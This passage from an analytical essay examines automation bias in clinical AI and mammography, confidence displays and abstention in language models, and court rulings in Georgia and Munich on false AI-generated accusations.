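Critics of the old rule had a good practical objection, however. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, they thought the rule forced developers to add artificial choices to their software when clinical guidelines pointed to one best treatment. A developer could have avoided regulation by adding two worse treatments to the screen, which wouldn't have helped anybody.

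Padding a list could even do harm. Suppose a program's first choice is right for 90 of 100 patients. When doctors see only that choice, they always follow it if it is right, and they follow it in 8 of the 10 cases where it is wrong. When they also see two alternatives, they follow the wrong choice in only 5 of those 10 cases and choose correctly in the other 5. Three fewer patients then get the wrong treatment. But if the alternatives lead doctors to reject the right choice for more than three of the other 90 patients, the list does more harm than good.

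The new rule depends on there being only one appropriate option, but the FDA gives only examples, not a method for deciding when that is so. Several antibiotics may suit the same infection, for instance. If the company wrongly concludes that there is just one option, the doctor sees a bad recommendation without any alternatives, and the FDA may never have reviewed the software. Gonzalez and Newberger also worry that risk scores and likely diagnoses could endanger patients if companies haven't validated them properly.

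There is little direct evidence on how much a list reduces automation bias. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of radiologists, describes the effect of different explanation formats on medical decisions as unclear. Lists can also pass on errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors, but not specialists, to diagnose rare blood diseases. The doctors gained much less when the model's answers were biased.

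### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Much of the best evidence on automation bias in medicine comes from experiments on reading mammograms. The FDA regulates software that reads mammograms whether it gives one answer or several, because the software analyses images. The experiments still show how often specialists follow a bad suggestion.

The best-known study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), predates current AI systems. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. They assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps determine the patient's follow-up. The system's suggested category was correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and deliberately wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

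| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Experience helped them resist the AI's wrong suggestions, but they still misread most of the mammograms where the AI was wrong.

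We can't tell from these figures how much harm the suggestions did, because nobody read the same mammograms without them. If inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right on their own, a wrong suggestion lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points, not 60. The figures do show that error acceptance was at most about 80% for inexperienced radiologists and about 55% for very experienced ones. The true rates may be lower, since some radiologists may have chosen a different wrong category. The upper limit for inexperienced radiologists is about the same as the rate at which people followed a chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles in Shaw and Nave's first study.

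A study published in July 2026 fills some of the gaps. It used a commercial AI system's real mistakes and had each reader look at the mammograms without AI, then with it six weeks later. The 10 readers worked for Britain's breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience, according to Taib, Partridge and colleagues in *Automation bias in action*. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, and that eye-tracking cameras showed they also examined these images slightly less closely.

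False alarms had the opposite effect, a difference that a single error rate would hide. Among healthy women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it, possibly because the AI showed a suspicion score beside each mark. A low score may have reassured readers about something that would otherwise have worried them. Taib and colleagues suggest that companies should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false alarms themselves.

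Readers don't always dismiss false alarms, though. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63%. The figure for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. A hospital that staffs its night shift with junior doctors might therefore need more accurate software than a specialist centre does.

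Automation bias can be severe without making the software harmful overall. Suppose a missed cancer costs readers 32 percentage points of detection, as it did for Taib and colleagues' readers, and the AI misses a share *m* of all cancers. If readers gain *g* points on the cancers that the AI marks, they break even when:

(1 − *m*) × *g* = *m* × 32

If the AI misses 10% of cancers, *g* is about 3.6, so a small improvement on the other 90% makes up for the loss. If it misses 35%, as it did in Taib and colleagues' test set of 40 cancers, *g* is about 17. The researchers were studying AI mistakes and needed many of them, so 10% may be closer to the miss rate in ordinary use. We would need to know both *m* and *g* in practice to say whether women are better off.

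### Doctors given faulty chatbot advice

In a randomised trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and about 70% did. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into some of the suggestions given to one group, while the other group's suggestions had no errors. The group with flawed advice did significantly worse, despite the doctors' training and their freedom to ignore the chatbot.

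Both groups had a chatbot, so the trial doesn't show whether doctors would have done better without one. It also used a 2024 model and errors written by the researchers. A current system might make fewer mistakes, but they might also be subtler than any a researcher would think to insert.

A chatbot's accuracy when tested alone is a poor guide to how much it will help doctors. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' reasoning, although the model performed well by itself. The doctors may have trusted the AI too little. The paper also cites a later trial, with different tasks, that found a modest improvement. Doctors can ignore good advice or follow bad advice, so the only way to find out how the software affects patients is to test it with doctors using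 it.

### The Swedish screening trial

Gommers and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in The Lancet in January. They randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, AI software scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

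The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Some are cancers the radiologists missed. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than under standard screening. This is a comparative standard with a stated tolerance, which *Nature*'s comparison of Wikipedia and Britannica lacked.

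Women screened with AI support had 1.55 interval cancers per thousand, compared with 1.76 per thousand among those screened without it, or 12% fewer. The difference could be due to chance, since the data were compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, but did not show that it was better. The evidence that AI improved detection was clearer. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in their reading workload, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial.

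These results already include the effects of automation bias. If a radiologist overlooked a tumour because the software hadn't marked it, and the woman was diagnosed before her next screening, the case counted as an interval cancer in the AI group. If a radiologist recalled a healthy woman because the software had marked her scan, the case counted as a false alarm. The 80.5% also reflects some good suggestions that radiologists rejected.

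The trial directly measured the product of error rate and error acceptance in the break-even formula. Requiring the software to beat standard screening by an extra margin, on the grounds that radiologists trust it too much, would therefore count that trust twice. An extra margin makes sense only when somebody has tested the software alone, as Oumi did with Google's AI Overviews.

The result depends on the conditions of the trial. Radiologists may trust the software more after using it for five years, and a hospital may buy a different product or employ less experienced readers. The figures also exclude any cancer that grew too slowly to be diagnosed during follow-up. Hospitals would need to keep counting interval cancers after they adopt AI to find out whether the benefit lasts.

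Gommers discusses overreliance in RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, which covers a different study. She says that following wrong AI suggestions could lead to missed cancers or unnecessary recalls, and she recommends highly accurate AI and radiologists who feel accountable for their own decisions. According to the RSNA article, the risk of wrong suggestions seems relatively low because AI has matched radiologists in several studies. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a large loss on a few cancers matters less than a modest gain on the rest.

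### Is it unreasonable to want fewer errors from AI?

Lenskjold and colleagues polled staff in Copenhagen, who said they would tolerate errors in 6.8% of cases from AI and 11.3% from humans. The staff may have been prejudiced against machines, or they may have been sensibly allowing for what they didn't know about the algorithm.

There is good evidence that the prejudice exists. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement from five radiology societies, describes the opposite of automation bias as algorithmic aversion, in which people reject information from an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) demonstrated this aversion in *Algorithm Aversion* by offering to pay people for accurate forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course. Participants could choose whether their pay depended on a statistical model or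 on human judgment. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform a person.

The Copenhagen team's scepticism after the algorithm got its first patient wrong may be an example. The algorithm's error rate in testing was 13%, so it had about a one in eight chance of getting the first patient wrong. If those tests had covered 100 X-rays, one more error would have raised the estimated error rate only to 13.9%, so the mistake was little reason to trust the algorithm less.

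However, Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The same hospital can also show both aversion and automation bias at different times. A department might reject a good algorithm because of one memorable mistake, then install another and follow its wrong advice for years.

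Uncertainty can still justify a stricter standard for an algorithm. Radiologists have a long record, but a hospital may know a new algorithm only from a small test. If the algorithm makes 7 errors in 100 test cases, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 13.9%. To be confident that the true rate is below about 14%, the top of the range for human readers in Copenhagen, a hospital would have to require a measured rate of no more than about 7% in a test of that size. That is close to the 6.8% the staff chose, although nothing suggests that they reasoned this way.

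With 1,000 test cases, the algorithm could make about 117 errors, an error rate of 11.7%, and give the same assurance. A margin based on uncertainty should therefore shrink as evidence accumulates. If people still insist on 7% after a test of that size, they need a reason other than uncertainty.

That reason could be that people accept AI errors more often than human ones. The staff's limit for humans was about 1.7 times their limit for AI, which is right by the break-even formula if people accept AI errors about 1.7 times as often. That would be true, for instance, if radiologists let through half of one another's errors but 83% of the AI's. Lenskjold and colleagues didn't measure either rate, but a hospital could do so by testing its radiologists and the algorithm together.

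## Confidence displays and declining to answer

A company could respond to the demand for extra accuracy by telling readers when its AI system is likely to be wrong. It could use a confidence display, which is a number, colour or phrase showing how likely an answer is to be right, or abstention, which means declining to answer. If readers checked the doubtful answers, they would believe fewer of the system's errors. By the break-even formula, the system could then make as many errors as the baseline source, or even more, without leaving people worse informed.

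### Checking twenty answers out of a hundred

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and accurately labels 80 answers as 95% likely to be right and 20 as 55% likely. We should expect 4 errors among the 80 (80 × 0.05) and 9 among the 20 (20 × 0.45), or 13 in total. A reader who checks only the 20 doubtful answers, and catches every error there, is left with 4 false beliefs. If she instead trusts every answer from a system that is right 91% of the time but doesn't label its confidence, she is left with 9.

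This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the marks, because she does more work with the first system. If she also checked 20 of the other system's answers at random, she would catch about 1.8 of its errors and be left with 7.2. She would still end up with fewer errors using the marked system, but only if she uses the marks and they are accurate.

| System | What the reader does | Errors she keeps |
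|---|---|---|
| Accurate marks | Checks all 20 doubtful answers | 4 |
| Accurate marks | Checks half of them | 8.5 |
| Accurate marks | Ignores the marks | 13 |
| Answers marked 95% are right only 85% of the time | Checks all 20 doubtful answers | 12 |
| No marks, 91% accurate | Checks nothing | 9 |

Overconfident marks do a lot of damage because she no longer checks the answers that carry them. If fewer than about 89% of the answers marked 95% are right, she would do better with the rival that shows no marks, even if she checks every doubtful answer perfectly.

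### Where the confidence figure comes from

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, sort the methods of estimating confidence into three groups.

One way to estimate a language model's confidence is to use its token probabilities. A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for each possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, a developer can compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Longer answers are harder, because a model can express the same fact in many ways. "Three days" may get a low probability only because "72 hours" was also likely. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by showing the model its own short answer, asking whether it was true or false, and using the probability of "true".

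A developer can also ask a chatbot the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. If the chatbot says in eight of ten replies that cooked rice keeps for three days, its agreement rate is 80%. This method catches guesses that vary between replies but misses mistakes the chatbot makes every time.

The easiest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any chatbot, including those whose token probabilities are secret. However, Steyvers and colleagues cite research that found it less accurate than reading the probabilities directly, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that the estimates are often too high even when the answer is wrong.

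### Measuring calibration error

To measure calibration, researchers usually group answers by stated confidence. In each group they find the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group × |average confidence − share right|)

In the example, if the answers marked 95% were right only 85% of the time, the calibration error would be 8 percentage points (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0). If they were right 89% of the time, the level at which the marks no longer provide a net benefit, the calibration error would be only about 5 points. A calibration error that looks small can therefore cancel the benefit of the display.

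A calibration error of zero doesn't prove that the marks are useful either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a system can achieve this by giving every answer a confidence equal to the system's overall accuracy. If our system marked all 100 answers 87%, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the reader wouldn't know which ones to check.

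Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as *CALIBER* (2026) does. The usual measure, the AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if the scores are no better than chance and 1 if they separate the answers perfectly. The marks in the example have an AUC of 0.78, counting ties as half. The Brier score combines calibration and separation by averaging the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A lower score is better. The example scores 0.088 with its two kinds of mark and 0.113 when everything is marked 87%.

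Recent results are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions, and two of them got better Brier scores than the human tester. Larger models and those that used more reasoning were generally better calibrated, but newer models were not always better than older ones. A company therefore can't assume that upgrading its model will improve the confidence marks.

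Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, set a much harder test. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 unsolved geometry problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and give each a probability of success. After an audit, they dropped 13 and had it attempt the remaining 87. The AUC was 0.714, so the probabilities were a useful but unreliable guide to which problems it would settle. Everyday questions may be easier to judge, but the 0.78 assumed in the example is not obviously pessimistic.

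### What people infer from an explanation

Most chatbots don't display a confidence figure, so readers have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well 301 Americans could do this. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all now old.

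The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the ordinary explanations did not do much better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, and they overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability, but most of it was missing from the explanations.

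Longer explanations from GPT-3.5 made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while some participants saw only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The average AUC for this task was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, a difference that could be due to chance. A company could therefore get users to accept more errors by making its chatbot's answers longer.

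Steyvers and colleagues also varied whether an explanation began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They then simulated a model that chose the phrase to fit its internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two matched. Participants judged the answers' accuracy better on both measures in this simulation, which suggests that even three simple phrases can be a useful confidence display.

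But participants who answered the multiple-choice questions themselves got no more of them right. They knew better which of the model's answers to doubt, but had only their own knowledge to replace them with. When they rejected an answer, their replacement was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answer they had rejected. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a similar result for numerical scores, which improved people's trust but not their decisions, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

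The reader in the example catches all nine errors because she has a reliable place to look things up. That place is often the same web search that the AI answer was supposed to replace. This limits the claim that a confidence display can replace accuracy.

### "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment on medical questions that Yazan and colleagues cite. In September 2023, 404 Americans answered eight yes/no questions. Some participants had no AI system and nearly always searched the web. The others saw AI answers, half of them wrong, based on replies from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and could also use other sources. For one group, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

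| Group | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI, no hedging | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI, "I'm not sure" on half the answers | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |

With the hedged phrases, people regained most of the accuracy they had lost by using a system no more accurate than a coin toss. The phrases helped mainly when the AI was wrong, though people still did worse on those questions than they would have without its answer.

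We can also estimate how often the AI could be wrong before it did net harm. Without hedging, participants gained 10.6 points when the AI was right and lost 31.7 when it was wrong, so they would break even at an AI error rate of about 25%. With hedging, they gained 12.3 points and lost 16.9, which raises the break-even rate to about 42%. These are rough estimates from a small set of questions, but they suggest that a system that hedges can be less accurate without doing more harm.

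Surprisingly, the hedges worked even though they contained no information about which answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues added them at random to right and wrong answers alike. The hedges seem to have made people more careful in general. Hedges that appeared mostly on wrong answers ought to work better.

The wording mattered. Phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's". Few people would expect "sure" and "certain" to differ that much, and the gap may partly be noise. But a company that used either phrase to mean 75% could not assume that readers would understand it that way. The rate was 68% for "I would answer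 it's", so an answer can be persuasive without claiming certainty.

### Marking the whole answer, each step or each word

A single confidence mark for a whole answer can hide that some of its claims are much more doubtful than others, so Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed marks help. They gave 192 Americans with degrees, none in medical jobs, eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no marks. The other three saw either a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or doubtful words shaded red. Everyone could open the links in the answer or search Google.

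| Display | Agreed with wrong answers | Agreed with right answers | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 83% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 55% | 77% | 62% |
| Each step | 52% | 82% | 65% |
| Each word | 57% | 89% | 65% |

None of the displays made people more accurate or less likely to accept errors. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The diagram of steps made people check less. They clicked a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no marks, and also searched less often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have been clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help. Checking less didn't measurably lower their accuracy.

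The marks themselves may have been poor, because the researchers used the model's ordinary confidence scores, including overconfident ones, to match what people see in practice. The red numbers in Spatharioti and colleagues' car experiment show that a display can work under good conditions, but a company that adds one to an existing chatbot shouldn't expect the same benefit without testing it on users.

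### Why language models guess

If readers can't be relied on to use the confidence marks, the system could withhold its doubtful answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why it often doesn't. The researchers asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

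Part of the explanation is that some facts have no pattern to learn. Correct spellings appear many times in a model's training text, but a private person's birthday may appear only once. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training, even if the text contains no errors.

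Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the tests that developers use to compare models discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, compares this to a multiple-choice exam in which leaving a question blank guarantees a zero. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

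Their remedy is to state a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is:

expected score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the target. With a target of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points (0.9 ÷ 0.1). An answer with a 95% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.5 (0.95 − 0.05 × 9), one with a 90% chance scores 0, and one with an 80% chance scores −1.

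In the earlier example, a system that answered all 100 questions would score −30 at this target (87 − 9 × 13). If it declined the 20 doubtful ones, it would score 40 (76 − 9 × 4). With a target of 0.5, where the penalty is 1 point, it would score slightly higher by answering everything (74) than by declining those 20 (72). The right amount of guessing depends on how much harm an error would do, so the same system might guess a film's release date but not a drug dose.

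A confidence target sets an absolute standard for each answer, regardless of how accurate the alternative sources are. A calibrated system that keeps to a target of 0.9 answers only when its chance of being wrong is at most 10%. But, as with the truthfulness standard, a system that never answers would pass, so the target also needs a measure of coverage (the share of questions answered).

### Fewer answers, fewer errors

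The follow-up paper gives an idea of the downside of declining to answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, February 2026) tested four leading models on SimpleQA, the question set that Oumi used for Google's overviews. It then added a safeguard in which the model answered each question twice, compared its two answers, and declined if they were inconsistent. The table gives approximate results per 100 questions before and after the safeguard, calculated from the published scores.

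| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

With the safeguard, Gemini 3 Pro gave 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good (10 ÷ 19), which seems likely for most questions that matter. Judged by accuracy alone, however, all four models would seem worse with the safeguard.

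Where possible, searching the web may be a better remedy than declining to answer. Google's overviews, which also used Gemini 3 by then, were right on 91% of the same questions that month. With the safeguard, Gemini 3 Pro made about as many errors as the overviews but gave 30 fewer right answers. But Kalai and colleagues point out that a model still has an incentive to guess whenever a search doesn't settle the question.

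Kalai and colleagues also told the models the scoring rule for each question. These leading models of early 2026 declined more often as the penalty for errors rose, but not nearly often enough when it was high. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so a system that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them.

Accuracy scores don't distinguish wrong answers from declined ones, as results from two smaller OpenAI models show. The older o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. The older model had the higher accuracy score but made nearly four times as many errors. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower score in the first test was not due to knowing less.

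Declining has an advantage over a confidence display because the reader can't ignore a missing answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that it may be better to withhold doubtful answers, particularly from people who disregard warnings. In the example, a reader who ignores the marks ends up with 13 false beliefs. If the system declines the 20 doubtful questions and she searches for the answers instead, she has 4 false beliefs plus any she picks up from the search. That is fewer than with the unmarked 91% system as long as the search misleads her on fewer than 5 of the 20. This isn't certain, because questions that are hard for a model may also be hard for a search engine, as Fernández-Pichel and colleagues found for health questions.

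But the system also withholds 11 right answers. Someone with a good library may not miss them, but someone with no other source might rather have an answer that is 55% likely to be right than no answer. For that person, showing the answer with a visible mark would be better than withholding it.

### Does visible doubt drive users away?

A company might object that customers will leave a chatbot that keeps admitting doubt for one that sounds sure. Some evidence supports this. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people's stated intention to use the system fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale when it said "I'm not sure". One participant called it "very non-committal" and didn't feel able to trust it. Li and Aral also found that highlighting doubtful claims lowered trust.

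However, the system in Kim's experiment was wrong half the time, and people did better without it, so they were right to want to use it less. The hedges appeared on half of all answers, regardless of accuracy. A good system would hedge less often, and users might come to value its unhedged answers. Impersonal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but", did not reduce people's intention to use the system, but they also did less to prevent errors. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, none of the three displays significantly changed people's overall trust in the system.

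A stronger form of the objection is that the first company to add accurate confidence marks could lose customers to a rival that hides how uncertain its answers are, even if the marks leave users better informed. This is especially likely if public rankings reward guessing. Changing the rankings, or requiring every company to display confidence in the same way, would be a better response than leaving readers unable to tell a guess from a well-supported answer.

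Many companies instead display a general disclaimer, such as a line under every answer saying that AI can make mistakes, which costs them little. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises research in which simple, persistent disclaimers could be effective, while marks on individual words reduced overreliance but often slowed people down and didn't reliably help them tell good answers from bad. So disclaimers shouldn't be dismissed, particularly if the alternative is a badly calibrated confidence display.

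But a disclaimer gives every answer the same warning. In the example, a reader who knew only that 13 of the 100 answers were wrong would have to check about 69 at random to catch nine errors. With accurate marks, she would need to check only 20. Few people will check 69 answers, and many who see the same disclaimer every day will probably stop noticing it.

A warning attached to a particular claim can also give the reason for the doubt. An answer about cooked rice could give the advice on cooling and reheating without qualification, then say that British and American guidance differs on how many days the rice keeps. The reader would then know which part to check and why it is uncertain, which they would not learn from "AI can make mistakes" or a 55% confidence score.

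## Court rulings on false AI answers in Georgia and Munich

A company that puts "AI can make mistakes" under every answer may hope that the warning will also protect it in court. In May 2025 a judge in the US state of Georgia accepted a defence that relied partly on such warnings. A year later a court in Munich rejected Google's argument that people can check its AI Overviews. In both cases the AI had made false accusations, but the facts and the law differed enough that the rulings conflict less than they seem to.

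### The radio host and the journalist

In May 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had filed against the attorney general of Washington State. ChatGPT replied that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. According to *Walters v. OpenAI*, a commentary on the case, the journalist recognised the error, checked the complaint and didn't publish the claim. Walters sued OpenAI anyway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes his lawsuit as apparently the first to allege that a chatbot had defamed someone.

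The court at first refused to dismiss the case, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that represented OpenAI. But on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment for several independent reasons, so the company won without a trial.

One of the judge's reasons was that the statement wasn't defamatory in the circumstances. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains that she asked what a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have concluded. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes her finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it "can and does sometimes provide factually inaccurate information". He had also admitted he didn't believe the accusation, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

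Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault. He argued that a careful company wouldn't release a system it knew could make up accusations. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. OpenAI had presented evidence that it led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters offered none to rebut it. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025) reports that he couldn't. He also conceded that the false summary had caused him no actual damage.

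The one person known to have read the accusation didn't believe it, so error acceptance in the break-even formula was zero, and it is hard to see what Walters should have won.

But the ruling is a weak basis for a general rule about disclaimers, because the journalist had the original complaint to check against. The two lawyers who cited ChatGPT's invented cases that same year were also professionals, and they believed what they read. A disclaimer is a much weaker defence when a customer has long since stopped noticing it, believes a false accusation and takes her business elsewhere.

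Cason's test for negligence could also be lenient in other cases. She compared OpenAI's efforts with those of other AI companies, so a careless company could pass if the whole industry were careless. Evans and colleagues' standard has the same weakness.

Two later suits against Google raise questions that the Walters case left open. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued in 2025 because Google's AI had allegedly told people that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result. If it can prove this, then unlike Walters, it has readers who believed the claim and a loss that followed. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google the same year over AI answers that he says falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. Unless he can point to people who believed those answers, his case looks more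 like Walters's.

### How two publishers became a scam

In the Munich case, Google suggested adding the word *Betrugsmasche* (scam) when someone typed the name of Verlagshaus24, a German publisher's online shop. On 20 January 2026, a search for both terms produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed supposed warning signs, such as luring customers into subscriptions they didn't know they had taken out, and advised readers not to pay unjustified bills. Another search six days later produced a different text with similar accusations.

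Google's system had confused the publisher with other companies. The judgment of Munich Regional Court I, LG München I (2026), notes that the first source listed was a law firm's warning about another business. The warning didn't mention the publisher or GeraMond, a related company that the overview also named.

On 2 February the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, and directed them to an online form. They filled in the form, but on 10 February a search still produced much the same accusations. Two weeks later Google asked for more information. At some point before the judgment, the overview changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

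On 28 May the court issued a temporary injunction barring Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It refused to ban two others. One was that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector. The court didn't consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had offered no evidence that it was false. The other was that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way and collected debts. The court said neither overview contained that claim, but the first overview, as reproduced in the judgment, ends with almost exactly those words.

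### Why Google answers for an overview but not for a link

Google argued that it was only running a search engine, which automatically displays other people's information, and so should be liable only if somebody told it about an obvious violation and it did nothing.

That is roughly the German rule for ranked links. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, decided that nobody could reasonably expect a search engine to vet every page before listing it. A search engine has no contact with the people who wrote the pages, and the internet would be almost unusable without search engines. If a website falsely calls a publisher a fraud, the publisher can sue the website or, if the violation is clear, alert Google and ask it to remove the link.

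The Munich judges thought an overview was different because Google's system had written it. The system had answered the question with a "Yes", arranged the material under its own headings and added its own advice, and only Google could influence the algorithms behind it. Above all, the overview made claims that the linked pages did not, and none of those pages connected the publishers to the other companies.

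The judges also found that the reasons for protecting search engines didn't apply. Google can check an overview against the pages it draws on without contacting the people who wrote them. People can also manage without overviews, because the links already make the mass of information usable.

They distinguished the 2013 ruling on autocomplete in a similar way, because autocomplete proposes a question, whereas an overview answers one.

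If the search engine rule had applied, the publishers might have had nobody to sue. No website had made the accusation, and they could have sued Google only if the falsehood was obvious. False claims about a company's business practices often aren't obvious. I find this the most convincing part of the judgment.

 

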